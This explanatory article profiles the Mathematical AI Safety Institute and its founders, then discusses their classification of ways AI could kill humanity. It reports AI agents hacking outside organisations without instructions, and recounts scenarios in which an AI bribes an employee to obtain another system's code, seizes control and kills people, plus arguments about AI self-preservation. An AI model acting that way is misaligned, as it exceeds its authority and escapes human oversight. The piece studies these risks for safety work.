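# The Mathematical AI Safety Institute of Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch

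## Tsimerman, Critch and the state of AI in 2026

The mathematicians Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), a research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, in September 2026. It works on AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. The founders are mainly concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built such a system so far. In an interview for Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman said that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence", and that mathematicians are used to working in that position.

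### Jacob Tsimerman

Tsimerman, 38, is a number theorist at the University of Toronto. His family left Kazan, Russia, for Israel when he was three and moved to Toronto when he was nine. He won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2003 and 2004, the second time with a perfect score, then entered the University of Toronto at 16 and finished his degree in two years. He earned his doctorate at Princeton in 2011 and then held a fellowship at Harvard. After returning to Toronto, he became the youngest full professor in the mathematics department's history, according to the University of Toronto's *‘Nobel Prize of mathematics’*. In July 2026 he received one of that year's four Fields Medals, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, awarded every four years to mathematicians under 40. The other three went to Yu Deng, John Pardon and Hong Wang.

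Describing what drives him, Tsimerman said in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that mathematicians like to talk about truth and beauty, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win". His doctoral adviser, Peter Sarnak, gave him problems that were probably too hard, including the André–Oort conjecture, and let him fail for a few months before giving him another.

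Yves André posed the conjecture in a limited form in 1989, and Frans Oort posed it more generally in 1995. It concerns geometric spaces called Shimura varieties, in which each point stands for a whole mathematical object. A few of those objects have far more symmetry than the rest, and their points are called "special". André and Oort conjectured that if special points fill out a region defined by polynomial equations, the region must itself have a special structure. An older and simpler theorem follows the same pattern. A number is a root of unity if some positive power of it equals 1, as with 1, −1 and $i$, and a pair $(x,y)$ is special if both numbers are roots of unity. The curve $xy=1$ contains infinitely many special pairs, because $1/x$ is a root of unity whenever $x$ is, while the line $x+y=1$ contains exactly two. Roots of unity are defined by multiplication, and only curves that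 are also defined by multiplication, of the form $x^a y^b = c$ with $c$ a root of unity, can contain infinitely many special pairs.

O-minimality, a tool from mathematical logic that Tsimerman and others brought to such problems, separates tame shapes from wild ones. Thomas (2026), in *The Fields Medals 2026*, gives the popular version of the definition, in which a shape is tame if any straight line meets it in finitely many points and intervals. A circle is tame because a line cuts it at most twice, but the full graph of the sine function is not, because the horizontal axis crosses it infinitely often. Logicians impose the condition on a whole family of shapes at once, including every shape that can be built from the others. Tsimerman, who has called number theorists "the pickpockets of mathematics", made his name with this borrowed tool.

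Tameness helps because tame shapes contain few points whose coordinates are fractions. Jonathan Pila and Alex Wilkie proved that, outside any pieces defined by polynomials, the number of such points with numerators and denominators up to $N$ grows more slowly than any fixed power of $N$. If we write $x=e^{2\pi i s}$ and $y=e^{2\pi i t}$, with $s$ and $t$ between 0 and 1, special pairs become pairs of fractions $(s,t)$, and a curve becomes a tame shape. If a curve with rational coefficients contains a special pair whose fractions have lowest common denominator $N$, the symmetries of the number system carry that pair to nearly $N$ others on the same curve. For large $N$ that is more than Pila and Wilkie's bound allows, so the curve can contain only finitely many special pairs, unless its tame shape includes a piece defined by polynomials. The curve $xy=1$ is an exception because it becomes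 the straight segment $s+t=1$.

The hard part of proving André–Oort was the lower bound, which required showing that the symmetries produce many special points from one. Tsimerman worked on that bound in his dissertation and combined it with Pila's method to settle an important special case. In 2021 he, Pila and Ananth Shankar posted a proof of the full conjecture. By then he, Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe had also used o-minimality to prove Philip Griffiths's 1970 conjecture about hidden algebraic structure in certain geometric spaces. The citation in the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* includes both results.

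### Andrew Critch

Critch came to AI safety more than a decade before Tsimerman. He grew up in a Newfoundland fishing village of about 250 people and started a doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2006, the year Tsimerman left it. He soon found he preferred algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, so he left with a master's degree in 2008 and began a new doctorate at Berkeley. Midway through, he switched to applying algebraic geometry to statistical and machine-learning models, and he finished in 2013. While still a student, he helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. He then worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street in New York, where Tsimerman had once interned for two months.

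From 2015 to 2017 Critch was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit. It was then the main centre for safety theory, the search for definitions, theorems and models for AI safety, as opposed to experiments on existing systems. In 2017 he moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. His work there has included proving theorems about how programs behave when they can read each other's code, and studying ways to keep companies and countries from racing each other to build AI.

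The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is no longer Critch's main job. Its *Our People* page lists him as a part-time research scientist, and he has worked there about a day a week since 2022. He spends most of his time as chief executive of Encultured AI, a company he co-founded in 2021 that now does business as HealthcareAgents. He also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles operations for research groups, and advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives out grants. Most of this work reflects a concern with extinction risk, the probability that AI leads to the death of all, or almost all, humans. Critch chose the subject partly because he thought other researchers were shy about discussing it. In 2025, he and Tsimerman wrote their first joint paper on it, which classifies the ways extinction could happen.

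### What a neural network is, and why nobody can read one

The systems that worry both men are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large array of numbers, its weights. In a language model, the program turns a piece of text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in many successive layers according to the weights, and produces a probability for every possible next word. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Engineers then run the program on text where they already know the next word and compute a penalty, the loss $L$, which is large when the program gave the right word a low probability. Calculus shows, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The training program moves all the weights $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers it:

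$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Here $\nabla L(w)$ contains those slopes and $\eta$ sets the step size. The program repeats this step over an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training work in much the same way but reward whole answers, such as those that people prefer or that a computer can check.

No one decides what a particular weight is for. The loss depends only on the network's output, so training can produce any set of weights that predicts well, and very many do. A single fact may involve thousands of weights, each of which may also matter to thousands of other facts. An engineer can read every weight and still have no idea what the network will do in a situation that the tests left out. In the Be Giant interview, Tsimerman asked how to "look at the pile of numbers" and extract what the network has learned.

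Interpretability research aims to read from a network's internal numbers what it has learned and how it decides. This matters for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Training rewards behaviour, and a network may behave well in training for reasons its developers would not like if they could see them. In his TIME essay *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) presents mathematics as the way to a precise and reproducible understanding of such systems.

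### AI overtakes mathematical research

Mathematicians had little time to get used to what these networks can do. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a colleague of Tsimerman's at Toronto, mocked inflated predictions about AI on social media, and the argument that followed led him to bet against an AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

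The turning point came on May 20, 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. OpenAI is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, which also include Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The refutation is the best known of the cases in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when there are $n$ points on a plane.

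A square grid of $n$ points with spacing 1 gives each point four neighbours at distance 1, or about $2n$ pairs. With spacing 1/5, each point has twelve such neighbours, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$ and so a move of three steps across and four up also has length 1. That makes about $6n$ pairs. Finer grids give more, but the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat that kind of growth, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat it, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. OpenAI calls this "a polynomial improvement".

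Tsimerman was one of nine mathematicians who checked the argument and rewrote it for human readers. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces its crucial ideas to earlier work in algebraic number theory, some of it from the 1960s. Roughly, the square grid comes from the numbers $a+bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole, and the new construction replaces these with much larger number systems, whose grids have many dimensions, then brings the points back down to the plane. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *刚拿完菲尔兹奖，他扭头加盟OpenAI* (2026), Tsimerman later admitted that he had tried this approach himself and dropped it because it took too long and such attempts usually fail. The report is second-hand, but it fits his remark in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AIs can "play for longer and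 in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". Some of the experts OpenAI consulted were less enthusiastic about the result, noting that a proof that Erdős was right would have taught mathematicians far more than a counterexample.

Fortune (2026) reported that in July Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, settled the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old question about when a map's input can be recovered from its output. In early October OpenAI released a batch of proofs, including one of the generalized quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers.

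Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function, which begins as the sum $1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\dots$, equals zero only at certain well-understood points and at inputs whose real part is exactly 1/2. Those zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. His hypothesis implies that the count of primes up to $x$ never differs from a known smooth formula by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. The generalized hypothesis extends it to the L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. OpenAI proved a weaker "quasi" form, which allows zeros with real parts other than 1/2 as long as those real parts stay a fixed distance away from 1.

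The weaker form is enough to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that would have upset the expected behaviour of the primes. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades trying to rule them out, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that seeing it done was "quite emotional". The stronger form, the full generalized hypothesis, matters in Tsimerman's own field. According to Quanta Magazine, a group based in France had proved André–Oort by assuming it, before he and Pila found a way around that assumption.

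Human mathematicians still have work to do, though it is changing. OpenAI's October batch also included a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, and people competed to shorten it. Quanta Magazine describes an elegant version that Ben Green of Oxford produced in conversations with an OpenAI model, with the note that "no human originality is claimed". It also describes a three-page version by Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who also used AI. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect the profession to survive by turning from priority and publication towards understanding, judgement and explanation. People had stated all of these problems precisely decades or more before a machine solved them, but few problems in AI safety have been stated so precisely.

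Tsimerman is gloomier about the profession. In the July profile he predicted that AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years, and nothing since has made that look rash. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears he would be preparing them for a career that may not exist. He has also moved his research towards AI safety.

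## From the OpenAI announcement to the new institute

At a press conference after the Fields Medal ceremony on July 23, 2026, Tsimerman said, "I'll be starting a position at OpenAI." Of the other three new medallists, one planned to keep working on partial differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI, and one had no idea what to do next. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, a Wall Street Journal profile by Cohen (2026), opens with this scene.

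Tsimerman expected to move to San Francisco within weeks and work on AI safety there, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026). Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, thought this was a poor use of Tsimerman's talents, writing on X that it was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager".

### Why he left mathematics

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that Tsimerman had two reasons. Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of mathematical research he liked doing, and he was very worried about the dangers of AI, particularly the risk that it could kill everyone. Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, now advises MAISI.

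The first reason has a lot to do with Tsimerman's love of being first, which Quanta Magazine described in its July profile. AI systems were starting to reach results before him. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, made a similar point about the move, noting that mathematics has no larger award left to win and that for "the competitive sort" the game "is now being played very differently". According to Cohen, when Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students, he turned away those who weren't engaging with AI.

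The second reason had been building for about a decade, as Tsimerman watched neural networks grow more powerful and concluded that people were not ready for AI to overtake human intelligence. He told Be Giant that when people ask which concerns about AI matter to him, his main answer is "all of them". These include the effects on society and the economy, bad actors, and good actors with different values, but he has chosen to concentrate on the science of superintelligence. In July, as BetaKit reported, he told the Toronto Star that no question today matters more than AI safety, and that he could do most about it from inside a machine-learning lab.

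At OpenAI, Tsimerman meant to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluate AI's progress, understand its decisions and make sure it does not lead to human extinction. He was giving up number theory but hoped to apply a mathematician's methods to a different subject, so Gowers's statement that he was giving up mathematical research does not conflict with Cohen's that he "is not leaving math".

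Reports also differ on whether Tsimerman gave up his job in Toronto. BetaKit reported that he was leaving the university, while Cohen reported a leave of absence, which normally allows a professor to return. The other evidence better supports a leave. Ten days after receiving the medal, he appeared on the podcast TOE, whose episode notes describe him as leaving academia "temporarily" but still grieving. Be Giant still called him a University of Toronto professor in September.

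On July 28, before starting his new job at a frontier lab, Tsimerman wrote on X that he was happy to see an open letter in which employees of such labs called for US infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development. In the preceding weeks, BetaKit noted, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their internal AI agents had hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions to do so.

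### Did he ever start at OpenAI?

In late August, Tsimerman apparently still planned to join OpenAI. On August 26, mathbabe's podcast *AI Skeptics* introduced an interview with him about his decision to move to Silicon Valley and work on OpenAI's safety team. In the week of September 8, he announced that he was co-founding MAISI and would be its scientific director.

It is unclear whether he worked at OpenAI in between. The Wall Street Journal's headline said he had "Just" taken a job there, but that can mean he had only accepted one, and in the profile Tsimerman speaks of a position he will be starting. The Israeli business daily Globes, which ran the profile in Hebrew on August 8, said in its headline that he had joined, but that headline is a version of the English one, so it adds little evidence.

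The coverage of MAISI's launch does not settle the matter either. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reported on September 8 that Tsimerman had taken leave from Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, but gave no date on which he started or left the job. Two days later, Be Giant described his shift from pure mathematics to MAISI without discussing the OpenAI job. Neither article quotes him on a change of plan.

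He may never have started at OpenAI, he may have spent a few weeks there, or he may be doing both jobs, since an institute can be independent of a company that employs its director. It takes time to raise money for an institute and plan a programme for January, so he was probably working on MAISI while still giving interviews about OpenAI. If so, overlapping plans are a more likely explanation than a sudden falling-out with the company, but this is guesswork until he gives his own account.

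Since September, Tsimerman has argued mainly for what mathematicians can contribute, most recently in his December 1 TIME essay. But according to Gowers, Tsimerman is "the first to admit" that something like an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians' work, especially in the short term.

### How the institute will work

MAISI is based in the Bay Area, near many of the large AI companies and a cluster of AI safety organisations. It is not affiliated with a company or a larger institution, according to Be Giant. Its stated aim is to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI's risks, and to encourage ways of addressing them.

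MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people developing the most advanced models. The first full research semester begins in January 2027. Neither Hemmadi, who gives the figure of 30, nor Be Giant says whether MAISI will also have permanent research posts. They also don't give the terms for visitors, such as what the institute will pay them or how it will choose them.

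A visit of this kind is a much smaller commitment for a professor than the move Tsimerman announced in July, because someone who can arrange a semester away need not give up a post or a research field. But most number theorists or geometers would arrive knowing little about AI safety, and could easily spend much of the semester learning what others have already tried.

The initial US$10 million comes from Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Hemmadi notes its association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. He gives no budget, but the sum looks generous for a single semester. It comes to about $333,000 for each of 30 visitors, well above what most mathematics professors earn in half a year. Even after paying for offices and administration, MAISI could probably run more than one semester or employ some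 people for longer.

Tsimerman is MAISI's scientific director. The September articles give no title for Critch and do not say how he will divide his time between MAISI and the company he runs.

The institute also has a scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed to join it when Tsimerman asked, although he does not consider himself an expert and was less concerned about extinction than Tsimerman was. He did not know how worried he ought to be, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. The panel is therefore open to people less alarmed than the founders, but Gowers names no other members, so its overall balance of views is unclear.

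Like a university mathematics department, MAISI will hold learning seminars, where participants typically take turns explaining existing work, and research seminars on new results. It will also set up working groups, invite guest lecturers and collaborate with other AI safety organisations. "We're not reinventing the wheel," Tsimerman told Be Giant. He wants newcomers to get "rapidly up to speed on existing theories" before they try to add to them.

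MAISI's larger break with academic habit is that it will skip peer review when necessary and publish ideas as lecture notes, blog posts or other quick formats, because Tsimerman regards the work as a race against AI's growing capabilities. In peer review, other specialists check a paper before a journal accepts it, which in mathematics often takes a year or more.

This is close to normal practice in mathematics, where researchers routinely post papers online before a journal has accepted them, and specialists start using them straight away. Lecture notes and blog posts go further, since they can contain half-finished ideas that no journal would take. That could help in a field still looking for the right definitions, where a promising idea may be useful long before anyone has a theorem. But errors may also circulate for longer, and other researchers will have to do the checking themselves.

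It may also hurt the visitors' careers, because universities rely heavily on journal papers when they hire and promote. A semester that produces only notes and blog posts is riskier for a young professor than for a tenured one. Tsimerman loves winning, but he now says that MAISI isn't interested in credit at all. He told Be Giant that it "would be thrilled to be scooped" if someone else solved the problem of safe superintelligence before the institute opened.

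## How AI could kill everyone: the founders' classification and the doubts about it

MAISI's founders want to stop AI from killing everyone, and people who hear this often ask how AI could do that. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tried to answer in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the year before they founded the institute. They sort events in which AI leads to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, into five classes and tell a short story for each. They hope that describing such events in public will help large institutions win support for preventing them. They suspect that even people who privately find the danger believable may feel odd about being the one to bring it up.

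### Five ways it could happen

The classification depends on who, if anyone, intended to kill. Critch and Tsimerman draw it as a decision tree and put each scenario in the first class that fits. This amounts to asking five questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

1. Did the deaths come about without anyone intending to kill? If so, the omnicide is unintentional.
2. Did a state intend to kill?
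3. Did some other human institution, such as a company, intend to kill?
4. Did individuals, or a small group of them, intend to kill?
5. Did an AI system intend to kill, without any human intending it?

Critch and Tsimerman count an event as intentional even if the intention was to kill only some people. If an army means to kill only its enemies but the war kills nearly everybody, they classify the whole event as intentional. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer who also kills bystanders has murdered them too.

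In the unintentional story, machines outcompete people. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. They are good company and argue well for their own sentience, so some countries give them legal rights. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, and before long they do nearly all the work and buy most of what it produces. Humans also become a minority of voters. Solar panels earn more than crops on the same land, so farming dwindles and food runs short. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects of the machine economy.

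The story about states describes a war that nobody can call off. Robots and cheap solar energy let countries manage without much foreign trade, so they have less to lose by fighting. They leave border defence to fleets of tens of millions of drones. Leaders who want to look tough program the fleets to attack automatically if any red line is crossed. Each counterattack crosses another red line and triggers another attack. Reversing the process is difficult and looks weak to voters, so the drones keep fighting while the countries' populations die.

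For institutions, Critch and Tsimerman imagine robotics companies that can mine, manufacture and defend themselves without outside help. One of them destroys foreign spy drones at its site and then attacks the foreign country without permission. Its own government sends in the police, the company responds with a covert cyberattack, and the government turns to military force. Similar conflicts break out between companies and governments elsewhere. Another company has secretly prepared a lethal pathogen, along with a vaccine for its staff. It releases the pathogen and tries to bargain with the vaccine, but negotiations fail and most humans die within months.

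The individuals in the fourth story are terrorists. Realistic simulated worlds have become popular entertainment, and some users compete to commit the worst atrocities in them. Destroying humanity starts as a joke but becomes a real aim for a few people. Some want revenge for past genocides, and others want AI to have a fresh start. They rehearse a worldwide attack in simulation, training themselves and their AI systems until they have worked out all the problems, and then carry it out.

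The last story begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that outperforms humans at all essential economic work. A social taboo confines it to closed facilities. Less general systems operate freely because most people think they have no goals. One of these, which produces content for a social media company, has learned a human-like desire to survive from training on human behaviour. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company, who hands over a copy of the AGI's code. The two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and their human allies win a war against everyone who resists. Once the machines can run an economy without people, they harvest the biosphere, including the survivors, for building materials and fuel.

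Critch and Tsimerman present all this as possible, not inevitable, and give no probability for any of the classes. Some of the dates in the stories have arrived without the events, but this doesn't refute the paper, because the dates are only part of the stories. The paper also proposes no remedies, because any remedy would give someone the power to prevent an omnicide, and who should have that power is a political question. A single coherent route is enough to answer "but how?", though the stories cannot show how worried to be.

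### Whether the classes are complete and separate

Critch and Tsimerman are right that every omnicide falls into at least one class, because either no one intended to kill or whoever did was a human, a group of humans or an AI. The hardest case to classify is probably a large leaderless movement, which is neither an institution nor the "relatively small group" of the fourth class, but that class can be stretched to include it. Critch and Tsimerman left out extinction through falling birth rates because it involves no killing and would happen less abruptly.

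Keeping the classes separate is harder. In the unintentional story, machines kill violent protesters "as pests", which sounds deliberate. The story stays in its class only because most people die of hunger. In the AI story, humans fight a world war before the machines kill the survivors. If that war had killed nearly everyone, transferred intent would move the story to an earlier class. It is also unclear whether the final harvest involves an intent to kill. A machine that wants only the carbon in human bodies may have no wish to kill humans, just as a builder who clears a wood has no particular wish to kill the beetles. Careful readers could therefore disagree about which class a story belongs in, although they would all find a class for it.

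Once they had settled such cases, the total probability of an omnicide would be a sum:

$$P(\text{omnicide}) = P_{\text{unintentional}} + P_{\text{states}} + P_{\text{institutions}} + P_{\text{individuals}} + P_{\text{AI}}$$

No one knows the numbers on the right, but the sum is still useful for judging objections, because an argument that one term is small may leave the other four unchanged.

### How Gowers came to take the risk seriously

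Gowers originally planned his October 2026 post as a discussion of this paper. He had long dismissed extinction risk and worried about climate change instead. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had been looking for a well-known scientist to question him about the danger. The recording never came out. Gowers thinks this was probably because he took the risk far less seriously than Yudkowsky did and had only beginner's arguments.

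He now describes debates like this one as having layers. The bottom layer contains the arguments people think of when they first consider a subject, the next contains the standard replies, then come the replies to those, and so on. He is disheartened when people who deny climate change repeat a bottom-layer argument whose answer takes seconds to find. He came to see that he had been doing much the same with AI.

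He had also avoided the subject partly on purpose. Years earlier he had declined to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. He feared that reading about AI would likewise give him duties he didn't want. He asked himself whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could face his small grandson without making a big effort to reduce it.

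Joining MAISI's advisory panel led him to look into the risks of AI. He read about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found parts of it disturbing. At a conference dinner, Jessica Wang, another mathematician who has turned to AI safety, gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He finished it within a day and thought it was better than he had expected.

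Gowers doesn't claim to have found a new argument. The main change is that he has read the replies to his own objections. He started with a book by two committed advocates, which is a one-sided source, and he says he is still far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. His experience is a reason to discount quick dismissals by eminent people who, like him earlier, haven't studied the question, but it isn't evidence that the danger is more likely.

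### The objection that AI has no wants

Gowers's main argument against Yudkowsky in 2025 was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. Others still make this argument. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concedes that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but doubts that we should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says that AI wants "nothing much".

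Animals cling to life because the ones that didn't left fewer descendants. A language model has no such ancestry, and its training does not obviously reward a wish to go on existing. Boudry and his colleague Simon Friederich have argued for a fairly relaxed view of how AI will evolve. Three biologists and AI scholars replied in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with a warning about "evolvable AI", and Boudry has since written a rejoinder. A lot depends on who does the selecting. As long as developers choose which systems to copy, selection favours what developers like, much as dog breeding favours what breeders like. If systems began copying themselves with variations, selection would favour the ones that spread, whether or not anybody liked them.

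Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can reason about an AI as though it had desires, even if it has none. A chess program feels nothing about its king, yet an opponent who expects it to leave the king undefended will lose. The same reasoning applies to self-preservation. If a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task when it keeps running and a 10% chance when someone switches it off, staying on improves its chances by 80 percentage points, whatever the task is. A system that is good at finding ways to finish tasks may discover that staying on is one of them, even if it has no fear of death.

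Critch and Tsimerman suggest another route in their AI story, in which a system trained to imitate people picks up some of their desires along with their language. This is plausible because human writing is full of people trying to stay alive, but a system can describe a desire convincingly without acting on it.

These replies defeat the simple form of the objection. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions, whether or not they wanted anything. But a narrower doubt remains, because an agent that pushes hard towards a goal during one task may drop it when the task ends, and an AI takeover would take far more persistence. Evidence about how systems behave over long periods could settle this, unlike arguments about the word "want".

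The objection also barely affects most of the classification. States, companies and terrorists have their own wants, and the unintentional case doesn't require anyone to want people dead. Even a complete proof that AI has no wants would remove only $P_{\text{AI}}$ from the sum.

### Long stories and the limits of intelligence

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) calls most doom scenarios "preposterous". His first example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that makes paperclips so single-mindedly that it uses human bodies as raw material. Critch and Tsimerman's AI story ends in nearly the same way.

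Pinker's letter replied to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a public debate. Alexander is also a co-author of *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) starts from one of the forecast's endings. In that ending, an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories, decides that people are in the way, and releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them. Drones then hunt down the survivors. Pinker adds that the forecasters' single most likely year was 2027, which was about six weeks away when he wrote. This is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

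Probability theory supports some of this incredulity. A story comes true only if every step happens, so each added detail makes the story less likely, even if more vivid. Critch and Tsimerman's AI story has about ten substantial steps, including the employee taking the bribe and the machines' allies winning the war. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a chance of $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. At 50% a step, the chance would be about 0.1%.

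But each story is only one member of its class. Any particular plane crash, described in enough detail, was very improbable beforehand, and planes still crash. To show that $P_{\text{AI}}$ is small, a sceptic would have to argue against every route by which an AI might kill people, including those that nobody has written down. This gives little support to the view that $P_{\text{AI}}$ is large, either, because we can't infer the routes' combined probability from how many we can imagine. We can estimate how often planes will crash from airlines' long records, but humanity has no record of omnicides.

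Another approach is to ask how people might survive. Technical barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments might ban it, powerful systems might have goals that leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. An AI takeover that destroys humanity requires all four protections to fail. If each has a 60% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is $0.6^4$, or about 13%. At 90% each it is about 66%, and at 20% it is less than 0.2%. Reasonable people could defend any of these inputs, so the method is mostly useful for finding where they disagree. It also leaves out people deliberately using AI to kill, which could happen even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

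Pinker's more specific objection is that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his case doesn't need anything so grand. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that there is no good argument that progress must stop just short of human level. He reminds Pinker of a 2022 debate about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and notes that they soon did. He also cites studies of rats, primates and birds in which different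 mental abilities are correlated, and points out that the AI models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

Alexander is clearly right about the general trend, and this year's mathematics is further evidence. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a machine can check a proof without a physical experiment. The terrorists in Critch and Tsimerman's fourth story work out every problem in a simulation, but a simulation of a pandemic contains only what its makers already know about immunity, travel and how governments respond, so rehearsing in it can't reveal what they left out. The story of the company with the pathogen is more believable on this point, since the company's robots build and use real laboratory equipment. The need for experiments would slow an attacker down and create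 chances to notice the attack, but it wouldn't make an attack impossible.

### What researchers estimate

The best evidence on expert opinion is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, described in Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Alexander thinks the figures would probably be higher today.

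This sample is better than a poll of people who work on extinction risk, who mostly chose that work because they were already worried. But the question covers more than Critch and Tsimerman's paper does. It includes humanity permanently losing power to machines, which people could survive, so the median for omnicide alone may be lower. Knowing how to build a neural network also doesn't make someone an expert on pandemics or war.

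Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains about vague wording of this kind, asking what outcomes could be similarly bad. He starts from a textbook formula,

$$R = H \times E \times V,$$

where the risk $R$ is the probability of a hazard, $H$, times the value of what is exposed to it, $E$, times how vulnerable the exposed thing is, $V$. The exposure is enormous, since it could include every future human life. But when people name the hazard simply as "AI", he says, they haven't said what is supposed to happen. Critch and Tsimerman's five classes go some way towards meeting this complaint by saying who would do the killing and how, although they offer no value for $H$.

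Public warnings in September 2026 were more alarming than the survey. Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that other researchers backed the warning. One of them, the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

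In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects that such figures have no data behind them but are presented with the authority of science. She also says the Anthropic forecast runs to 2030, although the post she quotes says a decade. According to Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker calls Alexander's own estimates, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, "moods with decimal points".

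That description of the precision is fair, but it applies equally to low numbers. *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the risk at a few percent and argues that this is plenty to justify action. A commenter there guesses one in ten million over the next ten years, after noting that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. The commenter's starting point is based on data, but the data comes from species that never built AI, so it gives the risk we would face if AI made no difference.

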